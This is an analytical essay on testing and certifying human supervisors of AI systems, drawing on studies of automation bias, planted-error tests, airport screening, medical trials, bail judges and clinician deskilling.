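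The AI Act could make false alarms more common. Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on AI but not the tendency to reject its correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this omission may give providers an incentive to design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect. They accept that overcorrecting may suit the purpose of oversight better than correcting too little. Still, a certification test that counted only the errors caught would strengthen that incentive and would not show how many correct outputs a candidate rejected.

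### Sensitivity and decision threshold

One supervisor may catch more errors than another because they see the errors more clearly or because they are more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures these two things separately. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the supervisor can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, written *c*, is how much evidence of a problem the supervisor wants before rejecting an output.

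Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same measures to language models that check other systems' recommendations, and points out that the two explanations call for opposite changes in design. The remedies probably differ for people too. A supervisor with low sensitivity may need better information or more practice, while one with an unsuitable threshold may only need to know how often the system fails.

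If *H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For instance, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A negative *c* means that the supervisor is inclined to reject.

Suppose a suspicious supervisor catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 30 per cent of correct outputs, while a trusting one catches 70 per cent and wrongly rejects 10 per cent. Both have a *d′* of about 1.8, but *c* is −0.38 for the suspicious supervisor and +0.38 for the trusting one. Both would score 80 per cent on a test in which half the outputs are wrong. In live work with 20 errors among 10,000 outputs, the suspicious supervisor would catch 18 errors and wrongly reject 2,994 correct outputs, while the trusting one would catch 14 and wrongly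 reject 998.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can conceal differences like this one. It also argues that when a system recommends an answer, it can change how much evidence people require before they agree. A score from one kind of screen may therefore not hold for another.

The best threshold for accepting an AI's advice depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral threshold works best when they are about equally accurate. If the AI is more accurate, people do better by accepting its advice more readily, but doing so can make their decisions worse if they are more accurate than the AI. An issuer that copied its pass marks from another system's test could therefore reward supervisors for accepting advice too readily or not readily enough.

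A supervisor's threshold for overriding an output can also change after the test. Gaube and colleagues say that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence how people interpret warning signs. Overriding an output takes no extra work in an exam, but a supervisor who has to write a report after each override on the job may want stronger evidence first.

### How many errors a test needs

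Suppose an issuer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a supervisor catches at least 90 per cent of errors. Someone who catches exactly 90 per cent has a 0.9*ⁿ* chance of catching *n* errors in a row, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29. A perfect score on 29 errors is enough, because anyone below the required standard would achieve it less than 5 per cent of the time.

If the issuer allows one miss, this borderline supervisor passes with probability 0.9*ⁿ* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9*ⁿ*⁻¹, which first falls below 5 per cent at 46 errors. The table shows how well good supervisors would do on each test. It also shows how many outputs the issuer would need, on average, to collect enough naturally occurring errors for each test if one output in 500 is wrong.

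| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Chance of passing if someone catches 95% | Chance of passing if someone catches 99% | Outputs needed to find the errors naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% | 14,500 |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% | 23,000 |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% | 30,500 |

A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of errors, which is better than the issuer requires, would fail the shortest test about three times in four. The longer tests fail fewer good candidates without passing more unqualified ones, but they must include more errors for candidates to catch.

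Checking 14,500 outputs at one minute each would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks. Someone else would also have to establish which outputs were wrong. Testers plant errors to avoid most of this work.

The issuer must also measure false alarms. To show with the same confidence that a supervisor wrongly rejects no more than 5 per cent of correct outputs, the issuer needs to include 59 correct outputs and allow no false alarms. A test with 29 wrong outputs and 59 correct ones would last about an hour and a half. However, about a third of its outputs would be wrong, and people catch more errors when errors are common.

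### Rare errors are harder to catch

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment with X-ray images of luggage. Volunteers missed about 20 per cent of guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40 per cent of the same weapons when one bag in 50 did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport screeners have the same difficulty, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. They gave the screeners five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. The screeners did better on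 the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

The mammography study has the most direct lesson for certifiers. Nine months after the last planted case, Evans and colleagues had six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and half the cases had cancer. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, compared with 30 per cent in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The false-alarm rate was 27 per cent in the session and 20 per cent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.

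The rarity of cancers in the clinic may not explain the whole gap, because the session differed in other ways too, and only one radiologist had seen each planted case in the clinic. But a hospital that set a pass mark of 85 per cent for the session would have approved a group whose practice caught only 70 per cent in ordinary work.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The data did not show a smaller effect for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

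If only the threshold shifts, the sensitivity measured in a short test predicts live performance better than the detection rate does. The Boston figures only partly support this. The radiologists' *d′* was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so they seem to have lost some sensitivity too, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

Habit may explain part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "no" almost every time can start to say it too quickly. A deployer could cheaply reduce these errors by letting supervisors take back their last answer.

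### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, just as supervisors of reliable AI systems rarely see a real failure. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictional. The software records the share of these threats that each screener finds, and the airport uses it to decide who needs more training.

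Screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of the fictional threats that software inserted into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic when the items were loose in a tray, compared with 8 per cent when the threat was inside a bag.

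Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88 per cent is likely to overstate how many real threats the screeners would find. If they had spotted every unrealistic image, they would have found only about 82 per cent of the others. The score is more useful for ranking screeners, because those who find more fictional threats also tend to do better on a separate certification test. But an issuer with a fixed pass mark needs to know how many errors a person will catch, and it can't learn that from a ranking.

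Planted AI errors can look artificial too. A tester who changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in an AI-written note may leave the rest of the note describing the lower dose. Supervisors might then learn to look for clumsy editing rather than medical mistakes. One remedy is to reuse the system's real errors with the names changed. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe another, a version of the airport system in which staff combine the bag and the threat in advance and check that the result looks realistic.

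The airport score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who searched every bag would get 100 per cent. The queue would soon reveal that problem, but there might be no such visible sign if a supervisor rejected too many loan applications that an AI had correctly approved.

Planting errors can make people more vigilant. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 81 students found 68.7 per cent of the rare targets without planting, and 74.4 per cent of the rare targets that had not been planted when the researchers added extra ones. The share rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for the letter planted more often and from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for the other letter. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

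A supervisor who passes a test with planted errors may therefore do worse once the planting stops, which is a reason to keep planting errors after certification. This doesn't fully solve the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also increased false alarms.

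The effect of feedback seems to depend on when people receive it. Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told after every image whether they were right became even more reluctant to report rare targets. Becker and colleagues found that people who received feedback on planted targets were more accurate. The likely reason is that people who get feedback after every image are mostly told there was nothing to find, while feedback on planted targets reminds them that targets exist. Testers could tell supervisors about the planted errors they missed without confirming every correct output they accepted.

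### Failures that nobody has planted

Testers can plant only the kinds of failure they know about or can imagine. If an AI system fails in five known ways and an issuer wants the same confidence about each, a test with no misses allowed needs 29 errors of each kind, or 145 in total. A software update could still introduce a sixth kind, and the supervisor's score wouldn't measure their ability to catch it. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice on the five known kinds might not help much with the sixth, although the letters they used had less in common with one another than most real errors do.

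Even known failures can be so rare that people stop looking for them. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A supervisor could similarly achieve an excellent overall detection rate by catching one common fault, and still miss most examples of a rare and dangerous one. An issuer can guard against this by reporting a separate score for each dangerous kind of failure.

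An examiner can also keep a few real failures out of all training material and use them only in the test. This would partly show whether a candidate can notice an unfamiliar problem. Candidates may start telling one another about these failures, so the examiner would need a steady supply of new ones, perhaps from other organisations that use the same system.

### When the AI is more accurate than the examiner

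Every score depends on someone knowing which outputs are wrong. Suppose an AI answers 98 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the examiner who writes the answer key is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Among 1,000 outputs, the AI makes 20 errors, and the examiner correctly identifies 19 of them. But the examiner also marks 49 of the AI's 980 correct answers as wrong, so the key lists 68 errors. A perfect supervisor would reject only the 20 real errors and be scored as catching 19 of the 68, or 28 per cent. That supervisor would fail, while a candidate who shared the examiner's misconceptions would score much higher.

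The best answer keys are independent of anyone's opinion of the output. Evans and colleagues confirmed the cancers by biopsy and the healthy cases by at least two years without signs of cancer. A tester can also introduce an error into an output that later events have proved right.

Many decisions have no known outcome to check a supervisor's judgment against. For example, a company never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Fairness is even harder to test because, as Langer and colleagues point out, no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A test could show that a supervisor consistently applies the definition the employer chose, but not whether that definition was a good choice.

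For decisions like these, an issuer could have a panel of experts write answer keys independently, then drop the cases on which they disagree. This would make the marking fairer, but it would probably remove many of the cases where a deployer most needs a good supervisor.

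## Do training and certification make supervision better?

No published study seems to compare certified with uncertified supervisors of AI systems in real deployments. The case for certification therefore relies on indirect evidence, mostly from experiments with doctors and students and from records of judges overriding an algorithm. Practice with a system's failures seems to help more than a warning about them, but the lesson people learn from it is narrow. Some people also supervise much better than others, and they are hard to identify from a CV.

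Even a direct comparison of certified and uncertified supervisors could mislead. Suppose half of 100 candidates catch 80 per cent of errors and the other half catch 40 per cent. A perfect exam would pass only the better half, so certified supervisors would catch twice as many errors as uncertified ones even if nobody had learned anything. A hospital that hired only certified people would catch more errors, but a hospital that hired the people who failed would catch fewer.

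To test whether preparing for a certificate makes people better at supervising AI systems, a researcher could randomly choose which sites certify their staff first, and plant the same kinds of error at every site before and after. Nobody appears to have done this either.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians were given error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations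 for three of the six cases.

The physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average for the flawed-advice group includes some who may never have seen an error.

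The average also includes the three cases with sound advice. The group with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of all cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group was right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

The course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But all 44 had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25. The result supports Bauer's complaint that training records are a poor proxy for the ability to override a system, since every physician in the trial had the same record.

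Measuring the course's effect would require four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. Suppose flawed advice lowered scores by 20 points among untrained physicians and by 14 among trained ones, so that the course reduced the loss by six points. With 22 people in each group, as in the trial, the margin of error on that reduction would be about eight points either way, and the study could easily miss it. With 44 in each group, or 176 in all, the margin would be just under six points.

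A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 physicians, but they too had all received AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot with second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before working with a chatbot. There seem to be no published trials of training for people who supervise AI agents. They have to follow a sequence of actions and stop it in time, rather than judge a single diagnosis, so the medical trials may be a poor guide to what would help them.

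### A warning before the knee scans

Being aware of automation bias may not protect people much from it, though Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems to make that awareness possible. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 clinicians on 200 knee scans. Before they started, the clinicians learned how accurate the AI was, saw examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and were told not to rely on it completely, especially when it reported low confidence. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order.

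Overall, the AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. It corrected them in 833 of 8,000 readings and misled them in 132. Those 132 readings are the 45.5 per cent of errors that Bauer cites.

The scans that the AI got wrong matter most for a supervisor. The study's breakdown implies that the clinicians judged about 77 per cent of these correctly on their own, but only 67 per cent when they could see the AI's wrong diagnosis. They still did far better than if they had accepted every AI diagnosis, and they went wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of the scans that the AI got right.

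In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. They knew it made mistakes but thought the mistakes were obvious. Someone can evidently answer a written question on automation bias correctly and still fail to notice the bias in their own work. But the study had no group without a warning, so the warning may have prevented errors that we cannot count.

### Practice with failures

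The most useful experiment for designing a course is almost two decades old. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students manage the oxygen, pressure and temperature in a simulated spacecraft cabin. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could also click on the readings to check them for themselves.

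The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had found. Everyone then ran the cabin for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

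| Failure of the aid | Students with a warning only | Students who had also practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% did not notice the fault | 18% did not notice |
| Second missed alarm | 22% did not notice | 18% did not notice |
| Wrong diagnosis | Most made the wrong repair | Most made the wrong repair |

Practice made a large difference to the first missed alarm and almost none to the second. By then the warning-only group had seen the aid fail and seem to have learned the same lesson from it. For an AI supervisor, the first failure on the job may be the one that injures someone, so it is better to learn this in training. However, the groups were tiny, and the 18 per cent probably represents two people.

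Practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Across both groups, 74 percent of the students followed it, and a fifth of those had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which some students met wrong diagnoses in training instead. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not watch the cabin more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

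People therefore seem to learn to distrust a particular function of a system rather than the whole system. A course for the radiologist in the earlier examples should include both scans where the AI tool misses a bleed and scans where it marks one that isn't there. A certificate could list the kinds of failure its holder has practised on, since a new employer would learn more from that than from the number of classroom hours.

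Both experiments are limited evidence about professional supervisors. The students were new to the task, the aid failed three times in under two hours, and the test followed the training almost immediately. It is unclear how much the practice would help someone whose system next fails eight months after training.

### Experience and better screens

Long professional experience might improve supervision more than short courses, whose effects are uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

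| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a test using only such cases would not have shown that the veterans were better. With wrong suggestions, the veterans did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got most cases wrong. The invented AI was wrong in nearly a third of the later cases, and the radiologists were not treating real patients, so these percentages are not estimates of what happens in a clinic.

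Experience also helped Wang's clinicians. The odds that the AI would influence them, for better or worse, were almost five times as high for general orthopaedic doctors as for specialists in sports injuries. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a stronger effect among radiology residents who assessed written breast-imaging cases. The odds of being misled were 0.09 times as high for residents further along in their training as for their juniors. If an AI misled the juniors in half the cases, it would mislead the seniors in about 8 per cent. The study included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

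These results are a good argument for requiring knowledge of the field, which existing professional licences already test. They are less helpful for designing a course in AI supervision, because a week-long course cannot provide the expertise gained from ten years of mammography.

Changing what supervisors see may be quicker than training them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations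 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial combined two cues, so it does not show which one worked. The lights would also be less useful where the models make the same mistake, because a wrong recommendation would get a green light. Still, a deployer can install such a cue for all its supervisors at once, and it does not rely on them remembering a course. The result complicates certification, because someone who passes a test with the lights on may do noticeably worse at a hospital that doesn't have them. The certificate would therefore have to specify which screen it covers.

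Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead than to help. They estimate that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented about 42 per cent of the misleading readings, but would have reduced the clinicians' total errors by only 9 per cent, from 290 to 265. They calculated this from the existing readings and did not test the method in practice.

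### When the overseer shares the bias

In medicine, supervisors usually want to catch the errors, even if they fail to, but this is less often true in hiring and lending. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and published the results in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. The professionals chose between job candidates or loan applicants, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

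The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own prejudices also influenced their choices. In later interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment suggests that professional experience, which helped the radiologists, does not protect against an error that is common in the profession. The experiment did not, however, compare trained with untrained overseers. A course could teach a recruiter to look for patterns across many recommendations, because a single shortlist rarely reveals discrimination. But a recruiter who thinks the employer wants the biased result has little reason to use that skill. The employer would have to say in writing that fairness takes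 priority, and reward the people who act on it.

### Judges who override an algorithm

American bail judges are a rare source of evidence on how individual supervisors perform in real work. They must release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who miss a court date or commit a new offence. In many courts an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge may override the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies the judges of a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to introduce such a tool.

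Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved, for example by missing a court date, so it is hard to tell whether a judge's overrides of an algorithm help. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the same people. Of those 70, 12 misbehave, as do four of the ten whom only the judge would release, so the judge's total is 16. The algorithm would instead have released ten people whom the judge jailed, and we don't know how many of them would have misbehaved.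 If one would have, the algorithm's total is 13 and the overrides did harm, but if seven would have, the total is 19 and the judge was right.

Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing number because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and lenient judges released many people whom a strict judge would have detained. The researchers used the results to extrapolate what would have happened if judges had released everyone below a given risk score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look unskilled merely because they released more people. Different methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

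The usual criteria for a certificate would not have identified the best judges, who had about as many years of experience as the others and similar demographics and political affiliations. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in their backgrounds.

The skilled judges seem to have stood out because they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable benefit. The researchers suggest teaching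 judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they have not tested such a course.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing the public pressure of re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The effect faded soon after the vote, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A certifier who threatens to revoke certificates should expect supervisors to become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

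### Granting authority on measured results

If only a minority of people improve on the algorithm, a deployer could let everyone raise objections but let people override it in a given setting only if their past overrides there turned out well. This would avoid a weakness of exams with planted errors, which can't easily reproduce what a judge learns from talking to a defendant.

Luck is a serious problem for such a scheme. Imagine 100 supervisors who have each made 50 overrides. Ten are skilled and get 60 per cent right, while the other 90 do no better than a coin toss. If the deployer required 32 correct overrides, about three of the skilled supervisors would qualify, along with about three of the others. With 200 overrides each and a threshold of 114, about eight skilled supervisors and two or three lucky ones would qualify. A sensible deployer would test those who qualified on a second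 batch of cases before relying on them.

The deployer also has to find out what would have happened if the supervisor had left the output alone. This is easy for a machine that reads invoices, because an accountant can check the invoice later. Finding this out for bail decisions took random assignment, many judges and some difficult statistics. A small employer with two recruiters has none of these.

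Even a good record must be measured against the right outcome, so someone has to decide what a good override is before anyone can certify people for making them. The city's judges could be assessed because they had a narrow legal objective. But a child-protection worker may override a score to spare a family an investigation that would do more harm than good, and a count of later abuse reports would not measure that benefit.

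Restricting overrides would also make it harder for newcomers to qualify. They could record the overrides they would have made, but the court will find out whether a new judge was right only when the judge would have detained someone whom the algorithm released, not when the judge would have released someone who stayed in jail. It would therefore be easier for newcomers to prove that they can spot danger than to prove that they can spot unnecessary caution.

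### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that the problem is more fundamental than poorly chosen or untrained supervisors. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that people cannot do what the policies ask, such as judging the quality of a prediction and overriding it when it is wrong. Green argues that the policies then do harm by making it acceptable to adopt flawed algorithms on the promise that a human will catch the mistakes. When the human doesn't, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker rather than the agency or vendor, as in Elish's crumple zone.

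Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

A supporter of certification might reply that Green has shown only that unselected, untrained people oversee algorithms badly. The evidence partly supports this reply. One judge in ten beat the algorithm, the knee clinicians rejected two-thirds of the AI's errors, and a little practice helped students notice a missed alarm. The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong.

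But there may not be enough capable people. If only one candidate in ten were good enough, as was the case with the judges, an agency with 20 posts to fill would need about 200 candidates, unless training could raise the share. No trial has yet shown that it can. Selection also cannot work where outcomes are unknown, as they are for much of what governments decide.

The reply is an even weaker answer to the second half of Green's argument. Allegheny County's screening tool predicts further reports and removals from home, which are not the same as danger to the child. Call workers corrected some miscalculated scores, and better training might help them correct more, but they cannot change what the county chose to predict. Certifying them all might reassure the public about that choice, even though certification would not affect it.

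Certification fits better with Green's proposal if a poor result can count against the system as well as the candidate. An agency could publish a limit on missed errors, then test supervisors on a new algorithm before buying it. Suppose the algorithm makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and the agency's best supervisors catch two-thirds of the errors, as the clinicians did. Certified supervisors would still approve about 330 wrong decisions a year. If that exceeds the limit, the agency should reject the algorithm, however well its supervisors did in the exam.

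## When does a certificate lapse, and when is it withdrawn?

A certificate can lapse without anyone being at fault, because it expires or because the holder has had too little recent practice or has changed jobs. An issuer withdraws a certificate because of something the holder did or because they performed badly. A lapse can be automatic if the holder has a quick way to regain the certificate, but an issuer should have evidence before withdrawing one and give the holder a chance to answer it.

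Deciding when a certificate should lapse and when to withdraw it is harder for AI supervisors than for train drivers. An update can suddenly change how a system fails, and a good supervisor can fail a test through bad luck if it contains only a few planted errors.

### Recent practice at nuclear plants

Under Part 55, the rules for existing American reactors, an operator's licence expires after six years. It ends sooner if the operator leaves the plant or the plant decides they no longer need it. To renew it, the operator must have completed the plant's requalification programme and must state roughly how many hours they have operated the reactor. The NRC also considers their past performance, including any notices of violations.

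Operators must also meet a separate recency requirement. According to eCFR, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short keeps the licence but may not use it until they have worked 40 hours under another operator's direction, in the post they will return to. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. The employer then certifies that the operator's qualifications are current.

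Operators requalify in continuous cycles of up to two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Unless the NRC has approved an alternative programme, they also practise up to 27 operations and emergencies, depending on the plant's design. They practise 12 of these every year and the others every two years. The yearly ones include a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Operators can practise a large loss of coolant on a simulator, since most will never face one at a real reactor.

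Part 53, the newer set of rules, lets plants decide more for themselves. A plant that can deal with accidents without relying on its operators sets its own interval between requalification examinations and its own programme for keeping people in practice. But Part 53 requires the plant to take anyone who fails or doesn't complete the examination off operating duties until they have had any necessary retraining and passed a retake. Part 55 only allows the NRC to require more training before the operator returns.

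Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of individual applicability*, a Part 53 licence also stops applying as soon as the operator no longer has a job that may involve using the controls.

Removal after a failed examination falls between a lapse and a withdrawal. It results from poor performance, but nobody has to prove misconduct, and the operator can return after passing. This would suit AI supervisors well because it takes a weak supervisor off live work at once, and someone who can be back within weeks has less reason to fight the result.

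### Why counting shifts is not enough

A minimum number of shifts would be a poor recency requirement for many AI supervisors, because they can work every day without getting any practice at catching errors. Suppose a supervisor reviews 200 outputs a shift from a system that gets one output in 10,000 wrong. In seven shifts, the minimum in the nuclear industry, they would see 1,400 outputs, with only about a 13 per cent chance that any were wrong, so they would probably learn nothing about catching errors.

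A better requirement would set a minimum number of errors that the supervisor must encounter, for example ten a quarter, with feedback on any they missed. If the system did not make enough errors, the deployer could insert some. If a failure is too dangerous to insert into live work, the deployer could have supervisors rehearse it on a simulator every year, as nuclear plants do.

### Finding growths without AI

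Regular work with AI may weaken the skill a supervisor needs to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software ran only on certain dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

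In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without AI. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas become more common with age. But more of them were men, who have adenomas more often, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings. Workload is a plausible one, because the study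 counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used the software.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, was almost the same in both periods. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. The search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

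A newer Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

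The two results are compatible. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

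The Polish situation is more relevant to a certifier because most supervisors will keep using the AI. The study did not measure how well doctors catch the software's errors, but that skill overlaps with the one it did measure. When the software fails to mark a growth, only a doctor who is still searching the whole screen will find it.

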